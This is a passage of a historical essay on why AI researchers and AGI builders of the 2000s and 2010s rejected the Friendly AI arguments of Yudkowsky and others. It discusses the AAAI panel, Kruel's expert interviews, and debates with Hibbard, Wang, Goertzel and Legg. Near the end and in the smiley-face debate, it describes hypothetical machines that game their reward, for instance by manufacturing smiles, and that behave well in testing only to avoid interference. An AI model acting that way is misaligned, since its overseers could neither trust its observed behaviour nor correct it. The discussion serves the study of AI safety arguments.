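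The proposed remedies depended most of all on how people built the machine. To build a machine that treats its goals as hypotheses, or to prove that a change to its code leaves them intact, somebody has to know where in the machine the goals are and how they work. Yudkowsky was not simply imagining a list of typed rules; he warned in 2001 that a box labelled "Goal B" in his diagrams need not correspond to a single item in the machine's memory. That year he still considered it an optimistic assumption that the AI would be a neural network unable to inspect itself, because such a machine would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or resist its programmers. By 2006 he was more worried that the programmers could not see inside the networks either, and his "nightmare scenario" was a field full of powerful, mature techniques that nobody could use for Friendly AI without redoing thirty years of work.

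## AI researchers: why they saw no connection with their systems

Yudkowsky released *Creating Friendly AI* on 18 April 2001, hoping for useful comments from AI researchers. McCullagh covered it for *Wired* the next day in *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001) and reported that academics did not seem interested. One well-known researcher, whom he did not name, told him, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code."

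The book was 750 kilobytes long, so unless this researcher had seen a draft, he or she can hardly have read it. But the reply was not unreasonable, since anyone can see when a program fails, and after two AI winters researchers had good reason to prefer programs to designs on paper. It was also fair to ask this of Yudkowsky in particular. He told McCullagh that the institute had something "pretty near the code level" that any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement. Code would have shown whether this was true, but by his own later account, he decided at the end of 2002 that he was not ready to write any.

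The demand for a running example is a less convincing answer to Yudkowsky's warning. Nobody could have provided one, because his point was that people should work out the goals of the machine he feared before they built it.

Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, told McCullagh that as a practical matter he was "not concerned at all" about friendliness. He argued that it would be relatively easy to solve compared with the enormous challenges of building anything researchers could call reasonably intelligent.

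Taken literally, this doesn't follow, since one problem can be very hard without making another easy, but a similar argument is stronger. To build an intelligent machine, researchers would have to work out how it represents the world, understands language and chooses actions, and by then they would know much of what they needed to give it decent goals. This assumes that researchers understand what they build, which was natural to assume in 2001, when engineers could explain how an expert system or a chess program reached its answers. Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a field whose engineers could no longer explain how their systems reached their answers.

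Researchers were still giving Halevy's answer ten years later. In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member with no academic post, began emailing experts to ask about risks from AI. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina told him that he had long had such questions and was surprised that people were not more concerned, but that he was not worried because the problems with AI seemed so difficult. Peter Bentley of University College London said he wished the field were on track to create something as clever as a frog. Pat Hayes, who had worked for decades on giving machines common sense, made a more careful version of the demand for running code when he said that nobody had ever technically demonstrated self-modification in any useful sense.

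Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona accepted more of the writers' reasoning than most researchers did. He was quite sure that a machine that could understand what it read would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months, a view close to Yudkowsky's idea of a fast takeoff. But he put the chance of human extinction near zero "from where I sit today", because no one was yet close to building a machine with that ability.

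Cohen's position is probably the best version of the practitioners' case, because it holds even if the writers were right about superintelligence. A researcher improving a speech recogniser in 2005 could accept the whole argument about paperclips and still have no reason to change the program. The recogniser had no goals about the outside world, no representation of its makers and no way of acting on them, and the writers had not suggested anything its designer should do differently. The distance between existing systems and the dangerous one the writers described is the best documented of the reasons researchers gave, because named people stated it in their own words at the time.

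### The profession's own panel

The closest thing to a collective answer came in 2009 from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The year before, its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. The members knew very well what AI systems could do. They included Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanford's driverless car Stanley.

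They discussed the subject by email and telephone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The group photograph shows 19 of them. That August the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), which described the work of three subgroups.

The subgroup on "pace, concerns, control" covered the Friendly AI writers' subject but treated it as a matter of popular belief, with the utopian hopes of Kurzweil and others at one extreme and the fear of intelligent machines encouraged by novels and films at the other. Its members did review earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. But the chairs name Kurzweil and Asimov and not Good, Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Omohundro, so a reader could not tell from their account that anyone had made a detailed case for catastrophe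 outside fiction.

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that these outcomes were unlikely and directing their attention to shorter-term problems that researchers could act on. But some panellists also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds, and the chairs expected this to clarify how likely each kind was. This suggests that the panel's confidence did not come from a detailed analysis, though someone can think a vague idea unlikely and still want it made precise.

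Horvitz and Selman refer to a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" without setting it out. They come closest to giving one when they compare their panel's meeting at Asilomar with one held there in 1975, where molecular biologists discussed the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The chairs thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had just learned to modify genetic material, events were moving fast, and there had recently been a moratorium on the research. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing.

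The comparison with the biologists is a serious argument, because they already had the ability that worried them and could say which experiments to stop. AI researchers in 2009 could not have named an experiment whose cancellation would make an intelligence explosion less likely. But the comparison is a better argument for a lack of urgency than for thinking the outcomes unlikely, since a field that progresses slowly may still produce something dangerous.

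The panel was willing to prepare for dangers that had yet to appear. Its second subgroup, on shorter-term challenges, considered how criminals or hostile governments might use AI. Future viruses and worms might learn about a person over a long period and then secretly do something harmful. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had done this yet, but they recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts". The members could picture this threat as an extension of existing malicious software, and they could say which current research would help.

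Some other recommendations were close to what the Friendly AI writers wanted, though the panel made them for more ordinary reasons. It called for methods of understanding and verifying the full range of behaviour of complex systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties, and that could pass control smoothly back to people. The third subgroup, on ethics and law, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, how such systems might make or advise on decisions about medical treatment and weapons targets, and how people are affected by robots that only seem to care about them.

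Horvitz and Selman's phrase "overall skeptical" can't be taken as the verdict of all 25 panel members, because they report no vote, attach no names to opinions, and wrote before the panel had issued its final report. The phrase could describe a unanimous panel or one with several dissenters. The panel also left out the people whose ideas it was assessing. AAAI's list of members includes nobody from the Singularity Institute, and neither Bostrom nor Goertzel. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group would win the ImageNet contest three years later, was not a member either.

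The effort to reassure the public also began badly. On 25 July 2009, before the interim report appeared, the *New York Times* covered the panel under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

### Near dates without much fear

If researchers were calm only because they thought human-level AI was far off, those who expected it soon should have been more worried. Kruel's interviews with 37 experts allow a rough check, because he asked the same people about both the timing and the danger. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that he probably finished in 2012, while Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the last interview to 2013.

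Kruel asked each expert for the years by which AI had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe held up progress. Twenty gave all three dates, and the medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, according to AI Impacts. Half of the twenty therefore saw at least an even chance of such AI by 2035, less than 25 years away. At the time, ImageNet programs still got a quarter of their photographs wrong.

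He also asked how likely "badly done" AI was to cause human extinction. Most respondents seem to have found this implausible. The table gives nine of the answers, ordered by the date given for a 50 per cent chance.

| Respondent | Dates for 10, 50 and 90 per cent | Answer on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Monica Anderson, founder of an AI company | 2020, 2026, 2034 | 0.00 per cent |
| J. Storrs Hall, independent scientist | 2020, 2030, 2040 | Unlikely but not inconceivable, probably through a military doomsday device |
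| Pei Wang, builder of general AI | 2020, 2030, 2050 | Possible, as with all major technology, but "probability" makes little sense here |
| Laurent Orseau, AGI researcher | 2017, 2032, 2100 | Pretty low, if people take the risks seriously |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford University | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01 per cent this century |
| Brandon Rohrer, Sandia National Laboratories | 2032, 2052, 2072 | Less than 1 per cent |
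| Michael Littman, Rutgers University | 2050, 2062, 2112 | "Epsilon", meaning almost nothing |
| Tim Finin, University of Maryland | In 20, 100 and 200 years | 0.001 |
| Kevin Korb, Monash University | 2050, 2200, 2500 | No figure, but "every prospect" of AI that behaves reasonably |

Anderson gave the earliest dates in the table for a 50 and a 90 per cent chance, and the lowest possible estimate of the risk. She thought that any intelligence has to be fallible to cope with a complicated world, so people would always be able to unplug it, and that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could deal with the latest model.

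The wording of the question should also have kept researchers from giving a low answer just because they thought such an AI was far off. Kruel asked for the probability of extinction *given* that somebody builds an AI which can modify itself and which nobody has proved safe, or P(extinction | badly done AI). The overall risk by some date is this number multiplied by the probability that such an AI exists by then. A researcher who thinks the machine is three hundred years away can give a tiny probability that it will exist by that date, but this is no reason to give a low probability of extinction if it is built. When Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous", he was denying, on the face of it, that such a machine would be dangerous even if it existed.

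Some respondents clearly did not read the question that way. Cohen answered from his present standpoint. John Tromp, who studied algorithms and board games, did not expect that in his lifetime machines would match people's ability to hasten their own extinction. They were estimating the risk in the world they expected to live in, which is probably how most busy people would read such an email. The low estimates therefore mix two opinions, that the machine would be safe and that it wouldn't be built.

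Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave the most puzzling answers. He replaced "human-level" with his own test, the ability to do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. He saw an even chance that a machine would pass it by 2050, and a 90 per cent chance that such a machine would then improve itself to a superhuman level within five years. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 45 per cent chance of superhuman machines by 2055, yet he put the chance of extinction during the century at one in ten thousand.

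He warned Kruel that his answers might be hasty. He called LessWrong's goals extremely important, thought awareness of AI risk was too low, and wanted slightly more spent on safety at first and "vastly more" as AGI approached. But he thought terrorists with nuclear weapons were a greater danger this century.

Other researchers thought advanced AI was distant but still expected it to displace people. Michael Dyer, who wrote on language understanding, thought Kurzweil's date of before mid-century was at least fifty years too early. Yet he called loss of human dominance "a foregone conclusion" and put its probability at 100 per cent. He thought people would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. Donald Loveland, a retired specialist in automated theorem proving, expected full functional replacements for humans to take over a hundred years. He thought people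 were safe from AI for the present century, but put the eventual chance of their extinction or replacement at 95 per cent. He blamed evolution in general as much as badly made machines.

Some researchers who expected human-level AI soon did worry about it. Shane Legg gave it an even chance by 2028 and took the risks seriously. Eray Ozkural gave it an even chance by 2030, thought machines with selfish or expansionist goals very dangerous, and advised against building fully autonomous ones. Still, the interviews show that people's forecasts were a poor guide to how much danger they saw. Anderson and Hall already believed AGI was coming soon, so a writer arguing this would have told them nothing new.

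The median dates need to be read with caution because of how Kruel chose his respondents. He wrote to people who were well known, who turned up in searches for particular topics, or who had been suggested by LessWrong readers and earlier interviewees. AI Impacts classifies 27 of the respondents who gave usable forecasts: ten AGI researchers, thirteen other AI researchers, one futurist, and three who were none of these. AGI researchers were a tiny minority in the field as a whole, and these ten had chosen their work because they thought AGI was achievable.

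People who thought the question premature also tended not to give dates. Hayes, Bentley, Plaisted, Cohen and Tromp are missing from the medians. Hector Levesque, who worked on how machines represent knowledge, answered the question with "No idea". One anonymous expert called speculation about AI a waste of time and said the field was at an impasse until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein came along. Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied. The median of 2035 therefore reflects the views of people willing to forecast, who were probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

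Respondents also did not all answer the same question. Early versions asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", but Kruel changed the wording after Hayes objected that intelligence has no levels, since machines were already superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others. Kruel's definition of "badly done" also annoyed people. Korb pointed out that little outside mathematics is provable, so almost any self-modifying AI would count as badly done. LessWrong readers warned Kruel that the questions might make him look uninformed and put researchers off. One expert remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot," after reading the LessWrong comments under the answers, which may also have put researchers off.

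### Machines without ambitions

The researchers who expected AI soon and saw little danger pictured the machine differently. Hayes saw no reason why a manufactured system should have any emotional attitude to people, friendly or unfriendly. His superintelligent machine was like "an unworldly boffin who just wants to be left alone to think". It would answer people's questions but have neither the wish nor the means to change the world.

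Part of this doesn't answer the paperclip argument, since the paperclip maximiser does its damage without any feelings about people. But Hayes's boffin also lacks a lasting goal about the outside world, and both the paperclip argument and Omohundro's depend on such a goal. Hayes thought a machine would have ambitions only if somebody set out to build them in, and as far as he knew nobody was doing that.

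The AI researcher William Uther made the same distinction about his colleagues' work. Most of them were building tools that look for a way to do a given task, so they were working on "artificial intelligence, not artificial self-motivation". He expected problems more like the sorcerer's apprentice than the Terminator, and these worried him less because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. He added that an off switch is not hard to build.

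Yudkowsky had in mind a failure very close to that of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop before the house floods. Uther understood this kind of accident but disagreed about how bad it would be. His off switch would work on any machine that could not foresee its use, which was true of every machine he had worked with.

Hayes and Uther were right about most AI research, but at least one respected group was working on machines that act to achieve goals. Its leader, Michael Littman, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. He told Kruel he considered it a key technology for human-level AI because it dealt with "the algorithms behind motivated behavior". His programs pursued small goals in small settings, and some of them controlled robots.

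Littman dismissed the danger for another reason. He didn't believe that a machine could become much more intelligent just by thinking, because learning requires trying things in the real world and seeing what works. He put the chance of going from human-level AI to vast superintelligence at almost zero within days and 1 per cent within five years. Uther asked why, if a laboratory of fifty researchers is more intelligent than one person, there had been no "research lab singularity", in which each laboratory designs a better one. Hayes held that learning makes a person or a machine better informed but no more intelligent.

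Uther's question is a good one, though a laboratory cannot copy its best researcher overnight. In the same set of interviews, Hall suggested making 20,000 copies of a human-level program and organising them like Google or Apple, and thought the difficulty was cost. These doubts don't show that a machine's goals would be good, but if they are correct, the problem is more manageable, because people would have longer to notice something wrong while they could still correct it.

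### Broken promises, Kurzweil and Skynet

Researchers also had reasons to avoid the subject altogether, as the field had been embarrassed by its earlier forecasts. Levesque said that the technology was "well behind what was predicted in the past" and that people were therefore less concerned about its risks. Plaisted said that human-level intelligence always seemed to come later than people expected. Together with the AAAI panel's remark about disappointing progress, these comments document the effect of past promises fairly well, although only Levesque linked it directly to the lack of concern. Whether slow progress was good evidence about the future is a separate question.

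The association with science fiction is even better documented, and it plainly irritated researchers. Littman's group demonstrated its learning algorithms on robots because the public found them easier to follow than pages of equations. After every demonstration, however harmless, somebody asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Littman compared this to being asked "have you stopped beating your wife" and said it ended all useful discussion of the research. He thought the public was already hypersensitive to the risks and needed enough technical knowledge to judge them. Bentley told Kruel that a pot plant was more likely to take over the world than an AI.

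Many people also failed to distinguish the Friendly AI writers from Kurzweil. Peter Gacs, a theorist of computation who put the risk of extinction near 1 per cent, glanced at LessWrong before replying and thought it seemed influenced by Kurzweil's books, which he had not read. Hayes blamed Kurzweil by name for uninformed fantasies about AI. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* reports that its writer's 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The confusion harmed the Friendly AI writers, because Kurzweil was known for confidently predicting a date and a good outcome, while they argued that a good outcome would take years of work that nobody was doing.

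In his book *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees wrote of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Burden et al. find his scepticism perfectly reasonable, because the ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. But Rees is an astronomer, and he was writing about Vinge and Kurzweil. His remarks are evidence of how the Singularity looked to a scientist who took other catastrophes very seriously, but they are little evidence of why AI researchers ignored Yudkowsky.

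Yudkowsky had made the comparison with religion easy. McCullagh quoted him as saying he would not be surprised if tomorrow was "the Final Dawn", the last sunrise before machines turned the Earth and Sun into computing elements. When one researcher started a program he hoped would be something like an AI, Yudkowsky gave a 5 per cent chance that the Singularity was about to happen. He had also written that he could save the world because he was the only one who could make the effort. A researcher who first met the argument in McCullagh's article had good reason to stop reading before reaching anything about goals.

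It is harder to show that researchers dismissed the writers for being outsiders. A missing degree probably made some difference, but there is little direct evidence. The comments about Yudkowsky's background came from journalists. McCullagh gave his age, his lack of formal schooling and his SAT score, and wrote that he had done endless theorising and little programming, while Scientific American mentioned "the arrogance of the autodidact". Horvitz and Selman distinguished sharply between experts and the "non-experts" who thought the matter urgent, but neither they nor Halevy mentioned anybody's qualifications. Legg had a doctorate in the subject, but he later told TIME that a lot of people still found it "completely bonkers" when he talked about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose.

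## Builders of general AI: why they shared the aim and rejected the method

Some of the people who asked Yudkowsky for working code expected AGI as firmly as he did. On the day McCullagh's article appeared, Eugene Leitl forwarded it to the Extropians list. Yudkowsky grumbled that the transhumanists had finally accepted he was for real, and now he would face the same incredulity from everyone else. Leitl answered that Yudkowsky was certainly real but his project was not. He sided with the unnamed researcher who had called the book worthless speculation, and wrote that "nothing convinces better than a killer demo."

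Adrian Tymes agreed with Leitl. In *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, Tymes (2001) recalled offering to help program the language in which the institute's AI was supposed to run. Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes, but after many months, possibly more than a year, they had not arrived, and Tymes wondered whether they existed. Having built complex systems himself, he thought designers can easily overestimate how well organized a plan is while it is only in their heads, and that writing it down for other programmers exposes the gaps. He had once noticed a mistake in his own engine calculations only after posting them to the list, though nobody else reported one.

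Tymes took the prospect of advanced AI seriously. He thought that if Yudkowsky handled the sudden publicity well, the Singularity might come by 2010 with Friendly AI rather than in 2030 or later with unfriendly AI, but he put the chance of this at a few per cent at best.

Yudkowsky (2001) replied in the same thread 24 minutes later that the institute had one full-time worker, who had other priorities. He added that after he visited Webmind, Goertzel had asked him how to make a friendly version of it using its existing architecture, and he had dropped everything and written a paper with diagrams in about a week. Then Webmind closed, and he lost "the potential test case we were cultivating". So in 2001 Yudkowsky was looking for a real system to try his ideas on, much as his critics wanted.

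The lack of staff is a believable excuse, but it doesn't address Tymes's complaint. He had offered his labour, and he objected that nobody could tell whether an unwritten design existed at all. Matthew Gingell made the same complaint more rudely, telling Yudkowsky to unsubscribe and get some work done. On 24 April Yudkowsky asked people to discuss the parts of his vision that he had written up and to stop demanding the rest.

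Leitl was more pessimistic about AI than his remark about a demo suggests. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, quotes him as not caring what AIs want, so long as they are big, fast, growing exponentially and following their own agendas. Leitl expected such machines "very soon" if evolution shaped them. He could therefore think this project was unreal and still think somebody else's would be dangerous.

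### Tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a specialist in computer visualization at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepted most of what the Friendly AI writers said about the danger but disagreed with them about the remedy. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), he expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years and thought their values would determine whether people were safe. He didn't trust rules such as Asimov's laws, because he could imagine "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

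Hibbard wanted to give machines something like love instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex ones, with human happiness as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and value what they predicted. Hibbard saw some of the problems with this. A machine that maximised average happiness might let unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children.

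Yudkowsky raised his objection on SL4 in May 2003, three years before he included it in his chapter. He wrote that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a machine, and that it would seem to work until it was strong enough to replace people with them. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that a baby also starts with simple values, such as warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich attachment to its mother as it learns about the world. He added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. His account of how people develop may be fair, but he assumed that a machine would develop similarly, and babies have many evolved traits besides a liking for smiles.

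Yudkowsky's 2006 draft chapter replaced the mannequins with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" covering the galaxy, and introduced them with the story of the army's tank detector. The book's editors had asked him to quote specific people. Most of those who had made similar proposals had done so only in conversation or by email, but Hibbard had published his.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never suggested using a network like the army's, that a superintelligence would not mistake a molecular drawing for a person, and that he had replaced his 2001 proposal with a better one. He made the first two points more sharply in his public answer, *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006). He wrote that reinforcement learning is a framework that separates a machine's goals from how it achieves them, and that Yudkowsky had confused it with a single algorithm, the feed-forward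 neural network. He also objected that Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to recognise a face.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. A program can tell any two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. But it needs a rule to decide which photograph shows a smile, and the photographs do not contain that rule. The trainers supply examples, but many rules fit the same examples.

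Suppose, for example, that an image has three pixels, each black or white. There are then 2³ = 8 possible images, and 2⁸ = 256 ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. If the trainers label five of the images, each of the other three could be a smile or not, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit every label. For any image the program hasn't seen, four of those rules classify it as a smile and four do not. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky calculates the number of possible rules for a black-and-white picture 256 pixels square. It has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures, and 2 to the power of that number of possible rules. A program can choose among the rules that fit its labels only because its design favours some kinds of rule over others.

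If a machine is trained on photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, with no molecular smiley faces among them, its training data fit both "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile". A more intelligent machine would be better at guessing which rule its trainers meant, but if its reward follows the second rule, that guess gives it no reason to follow the first. Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that a neural network as big as a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

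Hibbard answered that nearly everyone agrees on what a human being is, so a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. In his 2004 design, one set of learning processes would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as the reward. A second set would learn how to act, with people's happiness as the reward. In an email of 15 June, Hibbard (2006) repudiated the hard-wired version. He wasn't sure it would inevitably fail, but he said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from it. He did not think anyone could prove that a machine would stay friendly for ever, so making that outcome "more likely" was about the best a designer could do.

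Hibbard was right that reinforcement learning covers many algorithms, and the tank story, which may be apocryphal, was poor evidence against any of them. The charge of contradiction is weaker. It would hold if the machine used its full intelligence to decide what counts as happiness, but in the 2001 proposal "relatively simple machines" recognised happiness and engineers then froze the result. The later machine could therefore be far cleverer than the recogniser that supplied its values, a problem that Hibbard's redesign addressed.

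Yudkowsky's enormous number shows that examples alone cannot determine the rule, but not that a learning program will learn a bizarre one. If every rule that fitted the examples were equally likely, no program could recognise a new face, yet Hibbard pointed out in 2006 that face recognition already worked quite well. People have to test a program on unfamiliar cases to find out how closely its rule matches a person's.

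Yudkowsky's best objection, added towards the end of *Magical Categories*, applies even if the machine identifies human smiles perfectly. It can still get more of them by surgically fixing people's faces in a grin than by making anyone happy. If the reward is people's agreement, it can manufacture things that agree. Robin Lee Powell put a similar case to Hibbard on SL4, in which the machine finds the pleasure centres in people's brains and leaves them switched on. Hibbard (2006), in the same *Two draft papers* thread, replied that nobody would recognise this as long-term life satisfaction, which people see in those who have love, friends and meaningful work. The machine would make the same judgement, he argued, so why would it do something people plainly didn't want? Powell answered that he would refrain because he cared what people said they wanted, while Hibbard's machine would pursue only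 what made them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say is part of how they express happiness, so the machine would take it into account.

They were still arguing about this in 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Singularity Institute's executive director, held a series of written dialogues with AGI researchers. In one of these, *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he and Hibbard agreed that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. But Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation". A confidence trickster, for example, may understand his victim's wishes very well without wanting to fulfil them. Hibbard had moved away from machines that simply collect rewards from their surroundings, because other researchers had shown problems with them, but he admitted that he had no proof of a solution.

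He did offer a reason for optimism. Linguists had spent generations writing down the rules of language, yet programs based on those rules worked poorly compared with programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real text. He thought people would be equally bad at writing down their values, and that machines might learn those too. This is a good argument that a machine could learn what people value, but it doesn't address Muehlhauser's point about motivation.

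By then Hibbard was more afraid of a machine that faithfully served the wrong people. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) had predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, which would choose the AIs' values whatever the researchers intended. He therefore wanted the law to require that machines protect everyone's interests. Even a perfect solution to the smiling-faces problem would not have resolved his disagreement with Yudkowsky, who had expected any regulations that Congress passed to be unworkable and trusted the most advanced projects to have the researchers best able to make AI friendly.

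### Raising a machine instead of designing one

Pei Wang of Temple University, one of the experts Kruel had interviewed, was building a general AI system called NARS. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, he complained that the institute's conclusions were mostly about a different sort of machine, which he did not think anyone would ever build. The typical example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

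Wang argued that the designer of an adaptive machine chooses only its initial goals. The machine derives new goals from the beliefs it acquires, and these can conflict with the old goals and override them. Its behaviour therefore depends mainly on its education, and a designer cannot guarantee a safe AI, just as parents cannot guarantee that their baby will never become a criminal. Even a machine with perfect goals might do damage in a new situation out of ignorance. Wang thought people would learn how to educate these machines mostly by "interacting with baby AGIs". He added that AGI researchers had ignored Yudkowsky's approach because nobody had bothered to criticise it, a claim that the earlier exchange with Hibbard seems to contradict.

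Muehlhauser replied that a machine can change its plans without changing its goal. If a superintelligence's only final goal is to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* within half an hour, anyone can predict that it will finish, even without being able to predict its every move. Such a machine would also have a reason to keep its final goal. He thought some safety work could be done without a baby AGI, such as the partly philosophical work of finding out what people want. He admitted that Friendly AI looked impossible "right now", but said problems often look that way before somebody has the key insight.

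Muehlhauser's distinction works only for a machine that keeps its final goal separate from its other goals, and Wang denied that an adaptive machine's original goals would keep controlling its behavior. If Wang was right, that is hardly reassuring. One LessWrong reader pointed out that children routinely grow up to be awful people, and that if nobody can make AGI safe, that is no reason to keep building it. Another reader answered that most children turn out average, which would be good enough. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power.

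Goertzel disagreed less with the institute than Wang did. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) begins with beliefs the two men shared, including that AGI was likely this century, that it might threaten humanity's existence and that people would have to take care to make it turn out well. In his 2010 post, Goertzel had argued against the stronger claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He called this claim the Scary Idea, and had looked for a clear argument for it without finding one. He thought it irrelevant that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly, because nobody would pick one at random. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot servants, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results before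 deciding what to build next.

Readers of these exchanges disagreed about who had to prove what. In LessWrong's discussion of the post, one reader thought that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy. Another asked how much empathy that reader had for a gut bacterium. Under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, a commenter argued that anyone who thinks great intelligence reveals something about a machine's goals should defend that view, and someone else replied that evolution tends to favour cooperation. Goertzel's reply about random minds shifts some of the burden of proof back to those who call disaster very probable. If people choose and train the machine, anyone who makes that claim has to show that this process usually fails, and the variety of possible minds doesn't show that.

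Shane Legg had already made the builders' case in 2008, in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where he doubted that anyone could solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design. Yudkowsky answered that "Do the right thing" was not a module to be added to an AI, and that Friendly AI research was AGI research that excluded unstable designs. Legg thought this made things worse, since one small group would be attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods than its many competitors. He proposed making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible, and preferred "a machine that will only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He asked for a concrete example in which this policy would be wrong.

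Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that a plan which people *know* has a one per cent chance of working already counts as a Friendly AI design, and that they should use it if they otherwise face near-certain doom. He objected to taking an existing AGI, adding some precautions and hoping, because he thought safety was such a small target that a near miss would be as bad as a wide one. Here the two really did disagree, because Legg expected AGI to be like cars or medicines, where partial precautions usually give partial safety, but neither had any evidence about AGI.

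Yudkowsky wanted a precise statement of what friendliness meant and a mathematical proof that the initial design had it, assuming the computer chips worked properly. Several commenters mistook this for a demand for certainty. Legg later compared a single coordinated effort to build a provably correct system to betting on one horse. He suggested backing several promising AGI teams, working on general safety ideas in the background, and concentrating on whichever design started making serious progress.

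A version of Yudkowsky's chapter came out in 2012 in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, with a footnote directing readers to Hibbard's reply. A response by the philosopher Colin Allen followed it. Allen was not building an AGI, but he made the engineers' complaint better than most engineers had. He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier. He could hardly fault Yudkowsky's warnings about choosing the wrong target or trusting a system in conditions it wasn't tested in, but he found them about as useful as telling an investor to buy low and sell high.

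Allen wrote that engineers start with existing designs, not just a target, and improve them through cycles of testing. A machine that reasons explicitly may fail differently from one that learns from the bottom up, and a superintelligence developed from self-driving cars may carry different risks from one developed from military robots. Yudkowsky had asked readers to "flash forward" to a superhuman AI without explaining how it had been developed.

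### Whether tests on weak machines carry over

Wang, Goertzel, Legg and Allen disagreed about how dangerous AGI was, but they reasoned about safety in much the same way. What can go wrong with a machine depends on how it works, and nobody knew how an AGI would work. Researchers could build limited versions, see what goals a design actually acquired and where it misbehaved, and correct it while mistakes still had minor consequences. Anyone who planned without such systems had to guess the design and might solve problems that the real one did not have.

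The Friendly AI writers thought this would fail at the last step, the move from a limited machine to a powerful one. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky points out that success on test cases gives a statistical guarantee only if later cases come from the same source. Suppose a machine gets one point for every smile. In the laboratory it helps its programmers, because that earns it 100 points a day and it doesn't yet know how to make artificial smiling faces. Years later it can make a million faces a day, while helping still earns 100 points, so it makes faces instead. Its goal has not changed, but the programmers could not have predicted the switch from its good behavior in the laboratory.

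A commenter on the post pointed out a worse problem, which is that a machine able to see that far ahead would behave well in the laboratory mainly to stop the programmers from interfering before it could make the million faces. The 100 points would be a trivial reason by comparison.

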